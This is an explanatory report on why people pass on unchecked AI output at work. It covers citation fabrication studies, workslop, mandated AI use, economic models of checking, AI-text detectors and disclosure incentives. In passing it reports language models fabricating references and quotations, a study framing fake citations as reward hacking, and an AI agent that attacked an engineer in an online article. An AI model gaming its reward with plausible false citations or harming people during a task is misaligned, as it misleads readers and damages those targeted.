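Academic references show the same uneven progress. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that the fabrication rate fell from 45 per cent with GPT-4o-mini to 11 per cent with GPT-5-mini, but rose from 49 to 57 per cent between two versions of Anthropic's small Haiku model. *GhostCite* (2026) found rates from 14 to 95 per cent across 13 language models, with the full GPT-5 at 51 per cent. It would be odd for GPT-5 to be more than four times as unreliable as its smaller version. The gap between the two studies probably comes largely from different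 tasks and definitions, so none of these numbers is a system's general fabrication rate.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test of AI-generated medical references, reported in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 published passages and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. The five models released in 2026 invented 35 per cent of their answers. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest overall rate, 10 per cent, mainly because it gave no reference for half of the requests. Of the references it did give, 21 per cent were fabricated.

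This was a hard test because the original reference in 50 of the 69 passages was itself a fabrication that had got into print, so there may have been no suitable paper to find. People also rarely use AI for references without letting it search.

Giving the AI real sources helps a great deal. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), language models chose citations from records the researchers supplied, and at most 1.2 per cent were invented. GPT-5 invented none. But the Deloitte case showed that supplying sources isn't a guarantee. Web search doesn't solve the problem either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found fabricated citations even when the AI could search, and *GhostCite* found that searching had no consistent effect.

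One proposed reason fabrication persists is that developers reward language models for answers that look well supported. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that a false citation looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't check it, and that most training leaves out such checks because they are expensive. If so, developers skip the check for the same reason users do.

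The strongest systems of late 2026 do better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations that users had flagged for errors, though it warns that error rates in those conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 language models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on Thai court cases. Models answering from memory almost never cited a section of Thai law that does not exist. That is encouraging, but a guessed section number will often happen to be real, which is almost never true of a guessed case name.

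Even when the researchers supplied the sections of law that the court had used, the commercial models reached the court's verdict in only 72 to 92 per cent of answers. The remaining errors were in applying the law to the facts, and a reader can't find those by looking up the references.

AI also invents things other than citations. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested how well AI reads Indian outpatient prescriptions. GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 each invented three or four entries per run on average, some of them about the patient's medicines.

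### Cheap checks and costly ones

Some of the questions a careful reader might ask about a legal citation take much more work to answer than others. The last column shows how many of the planted errors of each kind GPT-5 found in the test by Liu and colleagues.

| Question | What it takes to answer | Errors GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | One search | More than 80% |
| Does the reference belong to the named case? | The same search | More than 80% |
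| Does the case contain the quoted words? | Opening the case and searching its text | 95% |
| Are they on the cited page? | A copy with official page numbers, often available only by subscription | 53% |
| Does the case support the point? | Reading and understanding it | 83% |

The highest level of checking is judging whether the whole argument is sound, which may require redoing much of the work. The model has a single value of alpha for each worker, but a worker can be excellent at finding out whether a case exists and poor at judging whether it supports an argument.

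A Thai case in *NitiBench+* shows how little a quick check may reveal. A woman died, and her sister claimed a payment from the social security fund. The court refused the claim in 2014 because the law didn't list siblings among the heirs. Parliament added them the following year. A language model using the current text answered that the sister should get the money, and cited the correct section. Anyone who looked up that section today would find that it exists and supports the model's answer, even though that answer is wrong for this case.

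Errors of this kind are common in court. Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI errors, 933 of which include a real authority that doesn't support the point it was cited for. Demir also tested whether language models can recognise this problem by asking them which of five legal holdings a court had cited a case for. In 1,670 questions, the right holding was missing and the correct answer was "none of these". Six chatbot-style models chose a wrong holding in 38 to 86 per cent of those questions. Demir used mostly small, inexpensive models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest systems may do better.

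The model explains quite well why workers skip checks that take this much effort, but it can't easily explain why someone doesn't run one search. In the worked example, catching an error is worth 8 to the worker, and the effort of doing the task by hand counts as 2.5 on the same scale. Suppose the task takes an hour by hand, and one search would certainly reveal an invented case. If the chance of an invented case is one in fifteen, the search is worth about 13 minutes of the worker's time. Even at one in a hundred, it is worth about two minutes.

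A worker who skips a thirty-second search probably expects no error, expects to lose little if there is one, or assumes somebody else will look. Expecting no error is the simplest explanation, and it is the one the early sanctioned lawyers gave. It fits Deloitte's staff less well, given their training. They may have read the footnotes for style and felt that they had checked them.

The number of citations also matters, because even quick checks add up. Checking one citation may take thirty seconds, but the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000, which would take over eight hours at that rate.

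Workers may skip even a quick check if they assume that somebody else will look. If a worker thinks a colleague will catch nine errors in ten, a search that was worth two minutes of the worker's time is now worth about twelve seconds. The colleague may be thinking the same about the worker. A junior lawyer can expect the partner to read the brief before signing it, while the partner expects the junior to have looked up the cases. Both expectations are reasonable, but if neither lawyer checks the cases, one that the AI invented can reach the judge.

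## How do workload, orders to use AI and job insecurity add to the pressure?

People with heavy workloads have less time to check AI output. Employers who order staff to use AI reward them for using it, whether or not they check it. People who fear for their jobs also have a reason to keep quiet about using AI. The evidence is strongest on orders to use AI, because one company recorded every question its staff typed into its chatbot. The evidence on workload is mostly self-reported.

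### Workslop and overstretched staff

Researchers at Stanford University and BetterUp, a company that sells leadership coaching, coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks substance. In August and September 2025 they surveyed 1,150 US desk workers about it, describing it without using the word. According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, 40 per cent had come across it in the past month, and each case took an average of 1 hour 56 minutes to deal with. The Decoder reports that respondents estimated 15.4 per cent of the work they received was workslop. The largest share came from co-workers, but staff also sent it to their managers, and managers sent it to their staff.

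The researchers put the cost at $186 a month per affected employee, or more than $9 million a year for a large organisation. The second figure implies about 4,000 affected employees. Both figures are based on the value of the time recipients spent and don't subtract the time senders saved, so neither is a net loss.

It is less clear how many people send workslop. Axios reported that 18 per cent of AI users admitted sending AI-generated content that was "unhelpful, low effort or low quality". Four months later, *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) reported that 53 per cent had sent such work "at least some of the time". The survey asked people how much of the AI-generated work they sent was poor, so the 18 per cent may be those who gave a higher answer. One in ten said that at least half of it was poor.

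The senders' main explanation was that they had too much to do. Niederhoffer and colleagues add that companies have cut budgets, merged roles and given people more tasks without redesigning their jobs. In addition, 41 per cent of employees said leaders had encouraged them to use AI without giving detailed instructions. One company president complained of having to push AI through the organisation with no guidance except "use it everywhere every day". The researchers conclude that workslop is a failure of management, and that vague orders lead people to use AI mainly to show they are complying.

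They may be right, but the survey can't establish it. People who sent bad work have good reason to blame their workload, as do lawyers explaining an invented case to a judge. The researchers found that people who felt competent and in control of AI were half as likely to create workslop, but that may be because skilled people produce better work. Robichaux is BetterUp's chief executive and Niederhoffer its chief scientist, and their remedies, such as training and rebuilding trust, are close to what the company sells.

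Workslop also differs from unchecked output. A memo with no false sentences can still waste two hours of a colleague's time, and a fluent report with an invented source may not seem like workslop until someone looks for the source. Recipients also had to judge what AI had produced, and some may have blamed AI for a colleague's own bad writing.

AI may add to the workload. An eight-month study described in beSpacific's *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work* (2026) found that AI tools consistently intensified people's work. If new tasks fill the time that AI saves, people have no more time for checking than before.

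### Using AI to be seen using it

Some employers require AI use rather than just encouraging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that the online shopping company Shopify made effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. Such strictness is unusual. In a report quoted by Deel, which sells payroll and HR software, only 7 per cent of managers required AI use and tied it to performance evaluations.

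*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a large medical-device company in China that ordered its staff to use AI. In March 2025 the company gave about 5,000 employees, including sales, research and administrative staff, a chatbot that could search its internal documents. After a month, only 14.8 per cent had tried it. The chief executive's office then ordered everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Those who fell short got a warning the first time and faced a fine of about 2 per cent of average monthly pay if it happened again.

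The order brought in many new users. In April, 31.2 per cent of employees tried the chatbot for the first time, and another 9.1 per cent did so in May. But many aimed only to meet the target. Of those who used the chatbot at all, 12 per cent submitted exactly 200 queries and 95 per cent submitted no more than 220, with a rush before the end of each month. Gong and colleagues, who could read every query, found that 31 per cent were either off-task or word-for-word repeats of the same employee's earlier queries that month.

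In July headquarters lowered the target to 100, but some branches treated the memo announcing it as a guideline. Nineteen branches switched at once and 15 kept enforcing the old target until December, so Gong and colleagues could compare staff under both targets in the same months. The lower target cut queries by 30 per cent, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90 per cent of the drop. The number of useful queries hardly changed, and sales staff sold 7 per cent more.

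The rise in sales is surprisingly large for the time saved. The average employee submitted 29 fewer queries a month. At two minutes each, that would save about an hour, which is much less than 7 per cent of a working month. Branches that switched early may have differed in some other way, although sales in the two groups had followed similar trends before the switch.

The study covered people's questions to the chatbot but not their finished work, so it can't show whether they checked less. But the company counted only queries, so time spent checking an answer did not help an employee reach the target of 200.

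An order to use AI can do harm even if nobody games it. In the model by Huang and colleagues, the fast worker who is poor at finding errors gets a payoff only 0.4 higher from working by hand than from passing on unchecked AI output. Any reward for using AI worth more than 0.4 makes this worker switch to unchecked output, and the employer's payoff then falls by about a third. The reward doesn't encourage checking, because the worker gets it whether or not they check.

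The same reward may make people more open about AI. Atlassian found that the disclosure penalty was much smaller in workplaces that celebrate AI, and staff who are ordered to use AI know that their managers approve of it. But some then have a reason to overstate their use. In a survey reported in BetaNews' *Shadow AI?*, 25 per cent of US workers admitted exaggerating their AI skills. If everyone has to say "I used AI for this", recipients learn little from it.

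### What happened at Amazon and Meta

Large technology companies ran into the same problem when they measured AI use in tokens. The Decoder reported that Amazon wanted more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week and ranked staff by the tokens they consumed. Employees told the Financial Times that some colleagues ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the ranking, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Amazon said the numbers didn't count in performance reviews, but one employee said managers were looking at them.

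An employee at Meta built an unofficial ranking of the company's top 250 AI users, with titles such as "Token Legend" (Munis, 2026). *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) puts total use over 30 days at more than 60 trillion tokens, or about 700 million for each of the roughly 85,000 employees. Meta's chief technology officer defended heavy use, saying that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result.

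Meta had also announced that it would grade employees on their "AI-driven impact", WIRED reports. In September 2026 it told engineers that it would no longer use token counts or AI adoption dashboards to evaluate them. A spokesman called this a clarification and said that labels such as "AI Native" had never played a part in performance reviews (Cornelißen, 2026, *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*). But about two dozen employees who sued Meta over layoffs in July had linked those labels to how much people used AI.

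Amazon scrapped its ranking. By October it was telling engineers that AI use was not the goal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the company kept some AI metrics while admitting they were flawed. Other companies set limits. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T capped their employees' AI use. Microsoft limited its engineers' spending on AI, and 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* links such limits to rising prices and disappointing productivity gains. Cost seems to have been the main reason, so these changes aren't evidence that the companies had noticed people checking less.

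People who meet the target by using AI for real work they would otherwise have done by hand pose a greater risk to recipients than people who meet it by running a chatbot on pointless tasks. The pointless tasks waste money, but they mislead no client or colleague because nobody relies on the answers.

### Why careful work becomes harder to reward

Fahn and Li, two economists at the University of Hong Kong, argue that people would check too little even if their employers never ordered them to use AI. They note that AI has made polished documents easy to produce, so polish no longer indicates effort, while checking is still slow. Checking is also largely invisible to managers, who see the finished document. Since employers reward people for the documents they produce, people focus on producing more of them. Fahn and Li call this a rational response to how employers reward work, not a failure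 of work ethic.

Suppose an analyst is paid by the report and works eight hours a day. Each report takes seven hours to write and one to check, so skipping the check lets her produce 14 per cent more reports. If AI cuts the writing to half an hour, she can produce about five checked reports a day or 16 unchecked ones. Checking a report still takes an hour, but it now reduces her output by two thirds.

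*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) formally models part of this argument. In the model, a firm can't see a worker's effort, only whether the result is good, and it can't fine the worker for a bad one. Careful work always succeeds, but minimal effort succeeds only sometimes. To get careful work, the firm has to offer a large enough reward for a good result that the worker won't prefer to take a chance on minimal effort.

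Suppose a good result is worth 10 to the firm and a bad one is worth nothing. Careful work always produces a good result, and minimal work does so 60 per cent of the time. Careful work takes 4 units of effort and minimal work takes 2, with each unit offsetting 1 of pay. If the firm pays *w* for a good result, the worker gains *w* − 4 on average from careful work and 0.6*w* − 2 from minimal work. These are equal when *w* is 5, so the firm has to pay at least 5 to get careful work. Now suppose AI reduces the effort to 3.5 units for careful work and 0.5 for minimal work.

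| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's cost of careful work | 4 | 3.5 |
| Worker's cost of minimal effort | 2 | 0.5 |
| Pay needed for careful work | 5 | 7.5 |
| Firm's profit from careful work | 5 | 2.5 |
| Firm's profit from minimal effort | 4 | 5.5 |

AI has made careful work easier, but it has made minimal effort easier still, so the firm must now pay 50 per cent more to get careful work. If its workers have no better offer elsewhere, the firm can get minimal effort by paying just enough to compensate them for it, so it settles for that. Its profit rises from 5 to 5.5, while the worker loses the 1 that careful work used to pay beyond compensating for the effort. Together they get 5.5, down from 6 before AI. They would have got 6.5 if the firm had kept paying for careful work.

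The result depends on the assumption that AI reduces the effort needed for minimal work by more than it reduces the effort needed for careful work. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, found support for this in an experiment with professional illustrators. AI sped up their early progress but made further effort less rewarding, and a significant number gave up some final quality to save time. However, illustrating is very different from checking facts, and better checking tools could make the opposite true. If AI lowered the effort of careful work to 2 in this example, the firm would have to pay only 3.75. Fahn and Li accept that this can happen in mathematics, where software can verify a proof, but they don't expect it in strategy or consulting.

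The formal model is too optimistic in assuming that the firm always learns whether the result was good. If the firm noticed only half of the failures, a careless worker would collect the pay 80 per cent of the time instead of 60. The firm would then have to offer 15 to get careful work, which is more than the work is worth to it.

### Reasons for secrecy other than shame

Some people hide their use of AI because it works well for them. In Ivanti's survey, 36 per cent kept quiet to have a "secret advantage", and 30 per cent feared losing their job (Braun, 2025, *Employees are using AI at work but hiding it from their bosses*). People can have either reason without thinking that using AI is shameful.

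The Harvard Business Review article *Why Employees Aren't Transparent About Their AI Usage* (2026) describes employees hiding useful ways to work with AI as "the suppression of solutions". Earlier research on silence at work dealt mostly with people who hid problems, such as bad news or ethical concerns. With AI, people can also hide a method that cuts a three-hour task to 20 minutes. The article's opening, which OODA Loop reproduced, describes a 31-year-old physician who had written a prompt template that "produces astoundingly good results". He hadn't shared it with his colleagues, although they had told him they were struggling with the same tool and he believed the template would help them. His organisation had approved the tool, so he was hiding how he used AI, not whether he used it.

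A worker who reveals a faster method may just get more work. If a three-hour task now takes 20 minutes, a worker who says nothing keeps 2 hours 40 minutes, but a manager who knows can assign nine such tasks in the same three hours. When good performance raises the standard that an employer expects next time, economists call it the ratchet effect. By 2023, the management professor Ethan Mollick was describing employees who kept their AI gains quiet (Fortune, 2023).

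The evidence that people hide AI for this reason is mostly indirect. In a survey by the payroll company Gusto, 24 per cent of US employees thought their company profited from their use of AI while they gained nothing financially, according to EMARKETER's *Workers wary of AI but rely on it daily*. Employees who think this have little reason to give their employer the time they save, but the figure doesn't show how many keep it for themselves.

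There is better evidence for fear of replacement, though it concerns sharing knowledge more than disclosing AI use. Employers can train AI on records of how people work, such as emails, screen recordings and customer calls. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) model what happens once workers know this. Workers who reveal more of their know-how help the firm build a better AI system, which makes them easier to replace and weakens their position in later pay negotiations. It can therefore be sensible for them to hold some knowledge back. If everyone does so, output falls and the AI system is worse. Under some conditions, even the firm would gain by promising not to train AI on its workers' data.

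The researchers tested the idea on people who earn money by answering surveys online. Half watched a video explaining that companies can train AI on records of workers' behaviour, including their survey answers, and the rest watched a similar video without that explanation. The March 2026 draft had 971 participants, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*. Of those who saw the explanation, 41 per cent turned down a $10 bonus for sharing their past survey data, compared with 25 per cent of the others. This result is more convincing than answers to a question about an imaginary employer, because participants gave up real money and an AI system that answers surveys could take away this source of income.

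The 2025 draft describes a situation closer to ordinary work. Some participants had useful information in their private messages or AI prompt history. Those who had seen the explanation were about 6 per cent less willing to share any of it with their employer. The difference is small and is based on what participants said they would do.

Most participants who gave an opinion on the remedy wanted the right to sell their own data, but Cullen and colleagues argue that this could backfire. If two employees know the same things, the firm needs data from only one of them. Each can undercut the other, and both may end up with almost nothing. They could avoid this by bargaining together.

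The fear has some basis. Meta stepped up its monitoring of employees, apparently to collect training data for AI, while it was cutting about 8,000 jobs, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* reports that Meta later paused a plan to train AI on keystrokes, but some employees cited the plan as a reason to be wary of the company's newest AI tool.

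None of these motives discourages checking. Someone who secretly saves 2 hours 40 minutes by using AI has plenty of time to check the result. But colleagues who don't know that someone is using AI can't warn them about its flaws.

### A company that doubled its output

Pressure to use AI doesn't always lead to visibly worse work. He et al. followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the pull requests each engineer completed. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they go in. Completed pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, while the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly.

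Developers don't seem to have gamed this target as the Chinese company's staff did. The typical change grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting work into smaller pieces would have shrunk it. The order itself had little immediate effect. Output rose mainly as each developer used AI more, and He and colleagues attribute a gain of about one and a half times to this greater use. They can't tell how much of the remaining increase AI caused.

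The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Because the total number of pull requests more than tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

A low revert rate is reassuring, but it doesn't count faults that nobody notices or faults that developers repair with a new change instead of undoing the whole original. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or new ones from AI. They did find that, over the next two weeks, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

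Counting reverts also misses service failures, undiscovered security holes, and code that works but will be hard to maintain. Output reached double its earlier level only in the last month of the study, so many faults had little time to appear. Some faults may also take longer to notice because fewer people are reading the code. The researchers conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but they can't rule out slower damage.

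Applying the result to other kinds of work is also risky. Running and testing code automatically can show a developer that it fails, even if they have read none of it. But if an AI summary of a contract gives the wrong cancellation date, the date stays wrong until somebody checks the contract.

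## How likely is it to be found out?

Nobody has measured how often recipients discover undisclosed AI output. For most everyday documents, the chance of discovery is probably low, because recipients have to look for signs of AI use to find them.

People who pass off AI output as their own are found out in two main ways. Someone may recognise the text as AI-made, which exposes careful users as well as careless ones. Or someone may find an error that is hard to explain except by careless use of AI, such as an invented source, which mostly exposes people who didn't check.

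### Can software recognise AI text?

An AI-text detector scores a text by how closely its style resembles that of language models, and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives, which are human-written texts that the detector flags, but lets more AI text through. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that an organisation decide what false-positive rate it can accept and set the threshold to match. They tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages and AI versions of them. Only Pangram could catch nearly all the AI text while keeping its false-positive rate below 0.5 per cent.

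The best detectors are now very good at recognising text written entirely by AI. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested detection on about 36,000 documents. Pangram caught 97 per cent of the fully AI-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 human ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, also caught 97 per cent and flagged one human text, so a suspicious manager no longer needs special software. Another general-purpose model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did almost as well for less than three cents a document.

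One of these researchers works for Pangram, but the research group Epoch AI got similar results with detectors from June 2026. Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, flagged none of 495 human passages as AI, while a third detector, Originality.ai, flagged 19. All three caught almost every AI passage written from a simple instruction, but they missed 10 to 18 per cent of AI passages in a less typical style.

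Text that a person wrote and AI polished is much harder to classify. Some academic conferences let reviewers use AI to polish a review but not to write one. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, had AI polish reviews from 2017 or earlier. Although a "mixed" label was available in both detectors, Pangram labelled 3.1 per cent of the polished reviews as AI-written and GPTZero 3.4 per cent. For the original reviews, the figures were zero and 1 per cent.

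Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found far higher rates when AI rewrote published abstracts to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64 to 80 per cent of them and GPTZero 38 to 49 per cent. Saha and colleagues left out "mixed" verdicts and told the AI to preserve the structure and meaning, which probably explains part of the gap. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), an older version of Pangram flagged 43 per cent of human texts after one AI model had made only extremely minor changes to them.

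A detector can show that AI probably wrote or edited the text, but not who did the reasoning or whether anyone checked the facts. An analyst who checked an AI summary against every clause of a contract would get the same result as one who never opened the contract.

Karr and colleagues also tested abstracts as published. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 15 per cent of those from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero 9 per cent. Pangram's rate was 27 per cent in theology and 2 per cent in chemistry. The researchers point out that abstracts with long and academic words tend to get higher scores. But theologians presumably used such words in 2013 too, and neither detector flagged their abstracts then, so AI use probably explains most of the rise.

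Results depend heavily on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (2026) found false-positive rates ranging from less than 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent on academic papers written before ChatGPT by non-native English speakers. Running a second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that the commercial and open versions of Pangram made errors too similar for the two to count as independent readings.

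### How many honest writers would a detector accuse?

Even a very low false-positive rate produces many false accusations when an organisation screens everything. Suppose 10,000 employees each write one report a month without AI, and their company runs every report through a detector. If the false-positive rate is *f*, each employee's chance of at least one false flag in a year is 1 − (1 − *f*)¹².

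| False-positive rate per report | Honest employees flagged within a year |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 12 |
| 0.1% | 119 |
| 0.5% | 584 |
| 3% | About 3,060 |

The lowest rate is what Desai and colleagues found for Gemini, and the highest is roughly what Saha and colleagues found for polished text. A test with no errors doesn't rule out the rates in between, because a detector that wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of human texts would still have about a one in twelve chance of flagging none in a test of 495.

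The calculation also assumes that the detector's errors are independent from one report to the next. If one person's writing style tends to trigger false flags, that person may be flagged repeatedly, and a manager could easily mistake the repeated flags for strong evidence.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, measured this problem in applications to a US master's programme that required at least five essays. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8 per cent of people who applied before they could have used ChatGPT, and Pangram flagged at least one from 0.3 per cent. The rates per essay were lower.

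How much a manager should trust a flag depends on how common AI-written reports are. In the example, a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would produce 120 false flags from 120,000 honest reports. If other employees submit 1,000 AI-written reports and the detector catches 97 per cent of them, it correctly flags 970, so about one flag in nine is wrong. If they submit only 100, it correctly flags 97, and more than half of the flags are wrong.

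### Can people recognise it?

Most people are poor at recognising AI text, but some who write with chatbots all the time are very good at it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine people to judge whether articles were written by AI, as half of them were. The four who rarely or never used AI for writing recognised 57 per cent of the AI articles but also labelled about 52 per cent of the human ones as AI, which is little better than chance, though they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

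The other five readers, who often used AI for writing, judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong only once. Individually they were less reliable. The weakest recognised 59 per cent of the AI articles, and another mistook 12 per cent of the human articles for AI. The AI articles came from 2024 models, so these readers might do worse with today's models.

Knowing the subject doesn't seem to be enough to recognise AI-generated text reliably. In one experiment covered by the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57 per cent of AI-generated academic texts and 64 per cent of human ones.

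Suspicion can hurt a writer even if nobody accuses them. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied banned AI, but in 2025 GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56 per cent of applicants. The admissions office didn't use a detector. In a test, its officers were only moderately good at spotting AI essays, but they gave lower marks to the ones they suspected. In 2023 and 2024, among otherwise similar applicants, the chance of admission was 1.5 points lower for each AI-written essay, though differences the researchers couldn't measure may explain some of that gap. A rejected applicant would have no way of knowing that an officer had suspected them, rightly or wrongly.

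### Errors that lead back to AI

A fabricated citation is easy to detect because anyone can look it up, and the writer has few innocent explanations for it. People misremember titles and page numbers, but they seldom invent a whole book and its publisher by accident. Real people who are cited or quoted can also spot a fabrication, because they usually know what they have written or said.

Weak reasoning is much harder to trace to AI than a made-up source, because even a reader who notices it can't tell whether the cause was AI, haste or poor judgement. Deloitte could dispute the complaint that it had misused Terry Carney's article, but not the fact that the Crawford books didn't exist. Fear of being found out therefore gives people a good reason to check that their sources exist, but a much weaker one to check that their argument is sound.

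Ars Technica, a technology news site, had to withdraw an article within two days. On 13 February 2026 it published a story about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer whom an AI agent had attacked in an online article. The story attributed quotations to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. Ars Technica hadn't contacted him, but he read the story and pointed out that the quotations "never existed", as Techdirt reports. On 15 February the site replaced the story with an apology, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) confirmed that an AI tool had produced the quotations.

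False quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and truth, came to light five days after publication. Its author, Rosenbaum, describes what happened in *I wrote The Future of Truth* (2026). On 17 May 2026 a New York Times reporter asked him for the source of one quotation, and 26 quotations eventually failed scrutiny. The book had gone through five rounds of editing, which by his account caught obvious errors, such as dead links, but missed some of the plausible ones. He had disclosed his use of AI in the acknowledgements, so the reporter exposed the errors rather than the AI use.

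Both works were public and had many readers, including journalists. Fabrications can last much longer in documents that fewer people read closely. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes an audit, published in The Lancet, of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from one paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026, so some of the references had been in print for two years or more.

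Expert reviewers miss fabrications too. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. Three to five reviewers had assessed each paper. GPTZero found the fabrications by running 4,841 accepted papers through a citation checker and having people confirm the results. These findings don't show what share of fabrications reviewers miss, because papers in which they spotted one may have been rejected.

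The human confirmation matters because citation checkers also make mistakes. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a study of 50 survey papers on language models, reported that 17 per cent of references seemed not to exist. A second audit, using the papers' source files, put the fabrication rate at about 0.14 per cent. The checker had misread or misclassified most of the references it flagged.

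People are sometimes found out through evidence outside the text. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, reports that the Mississippi Free Press became suspicious of a columnist who used AI only when an invoice arrived in a different name.

### When silence pays

Suppose someone has used AI and is deciding whether to say so. If they disclose it, they face the disclosure penalty, *d*. If they stay silent, they face a different penalty, *e*, but only if the recipient finds out. When the chance of exposure is *p*, the average penalty for silence is *p* × *e*, which is smaller than *d* whenever *p* is less than *d*/*e*.

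Schilke and Reimann found that exposure reduces trust more than disclosure does, so *e* should be larger than *d*. For illustration, if *e* were 1.5 times *d*, disclosure would lose less trust on average only if the chance of exposure were above two thirds. If *e* were ten times *d*, the chance would only have to be above 10 per cent.

Even an excellent detector leaves the chance of exposure far below two thirds if people rarely use it. If a manager runs it on one report in twenty and it recognises 97 per cent of AI text, the chance is just under 5 per cent. The writer would then be better off disclosing only if exposure were more than about 21 times as bad for them as disclosure.

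Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model whether creators on platforms such as YouTube disclose their use of AI. In their model, viewers value labelled AI content less, and creators who hide it lose further trust and face a penalty if the platform catches them. As AI improves, the platform's best policy is to relax enforcement and eventually stop it, so the risk of being caught becomes a weaker reason to disclose. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, see a related problem in science, where researchers who disclose AI use bear the drawbacks themselves while the benefit goes to science as a whole.

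The break-even rule applies only to the decision to hide AI use. Rosenbaum had disclosed his AI use, and the false quotations still damaged him. An invented source that comes to light harms the writer whether or not they disclosed using AI, so *e* should include only the extra damage from having kept quiet. The risk that someone will find an error is therefore mainly a reason to check. Checking can even make hiding AI use more attractive, because removing the invented sources also removes the easiest way for anyone to find out about the AI.

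### Repeated use, conscience and old colleagues

If each report carries a 2 per cent chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure over 20 reports is about one in three. A single discovery can also cast doubt on everything else the person has written. Ars Technica reviewed its recent work after the false quotations were discovered. In November 2026, anonymous tipsters sent the Martello Journal, a small online publication, an analysis of one contributor's whole body of work. In *We Got Hosed* (2026), the journal says it is now convinced that the contributor sent it AI-generated material, which the contributor denies.

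Suppose an analyst has kept quiet about 20 reports and is about to hand in another. If she would lose 1.5*d* for each of the 21 reports on exposure, *e* is 31.5*d*, and silence is better for her only if the chance of exposure is below about 3 per cent. But if she discloses now, her manager may ask about the other 20, so disclosure would also do her more harm than before. She may feel she has to stay silent. Someone who discloses from the start avoids this, and later disclosures probably do less harm because the manager already knows.

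People may feel guilty about keeping quiet even if nobody finds out. If the guilt bothers them as much as losing half of *d*, and *e* is 1.5*d*, the break-even chance of being found out falls from two thirds to one third. If it bothers them as much as losing all of *d*, they will disclose even when exposure is impossible. But guilt won't make people disclose if they regard the AI's draft as their own work, as many respondents in the Use.AI survey did.

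People are probably also more likely to disclose AI use to someone they have worked with for a long time. A colleague who has read someone's emails for ten years is more likely to notice a sudden change in style, and both of them have more trust to lose. Disclosure may also do less damage to an established relationship. A consultant writing for a client they will never meet again has none of these reasons to disclose.

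## Have court sanctions made lawyers check?

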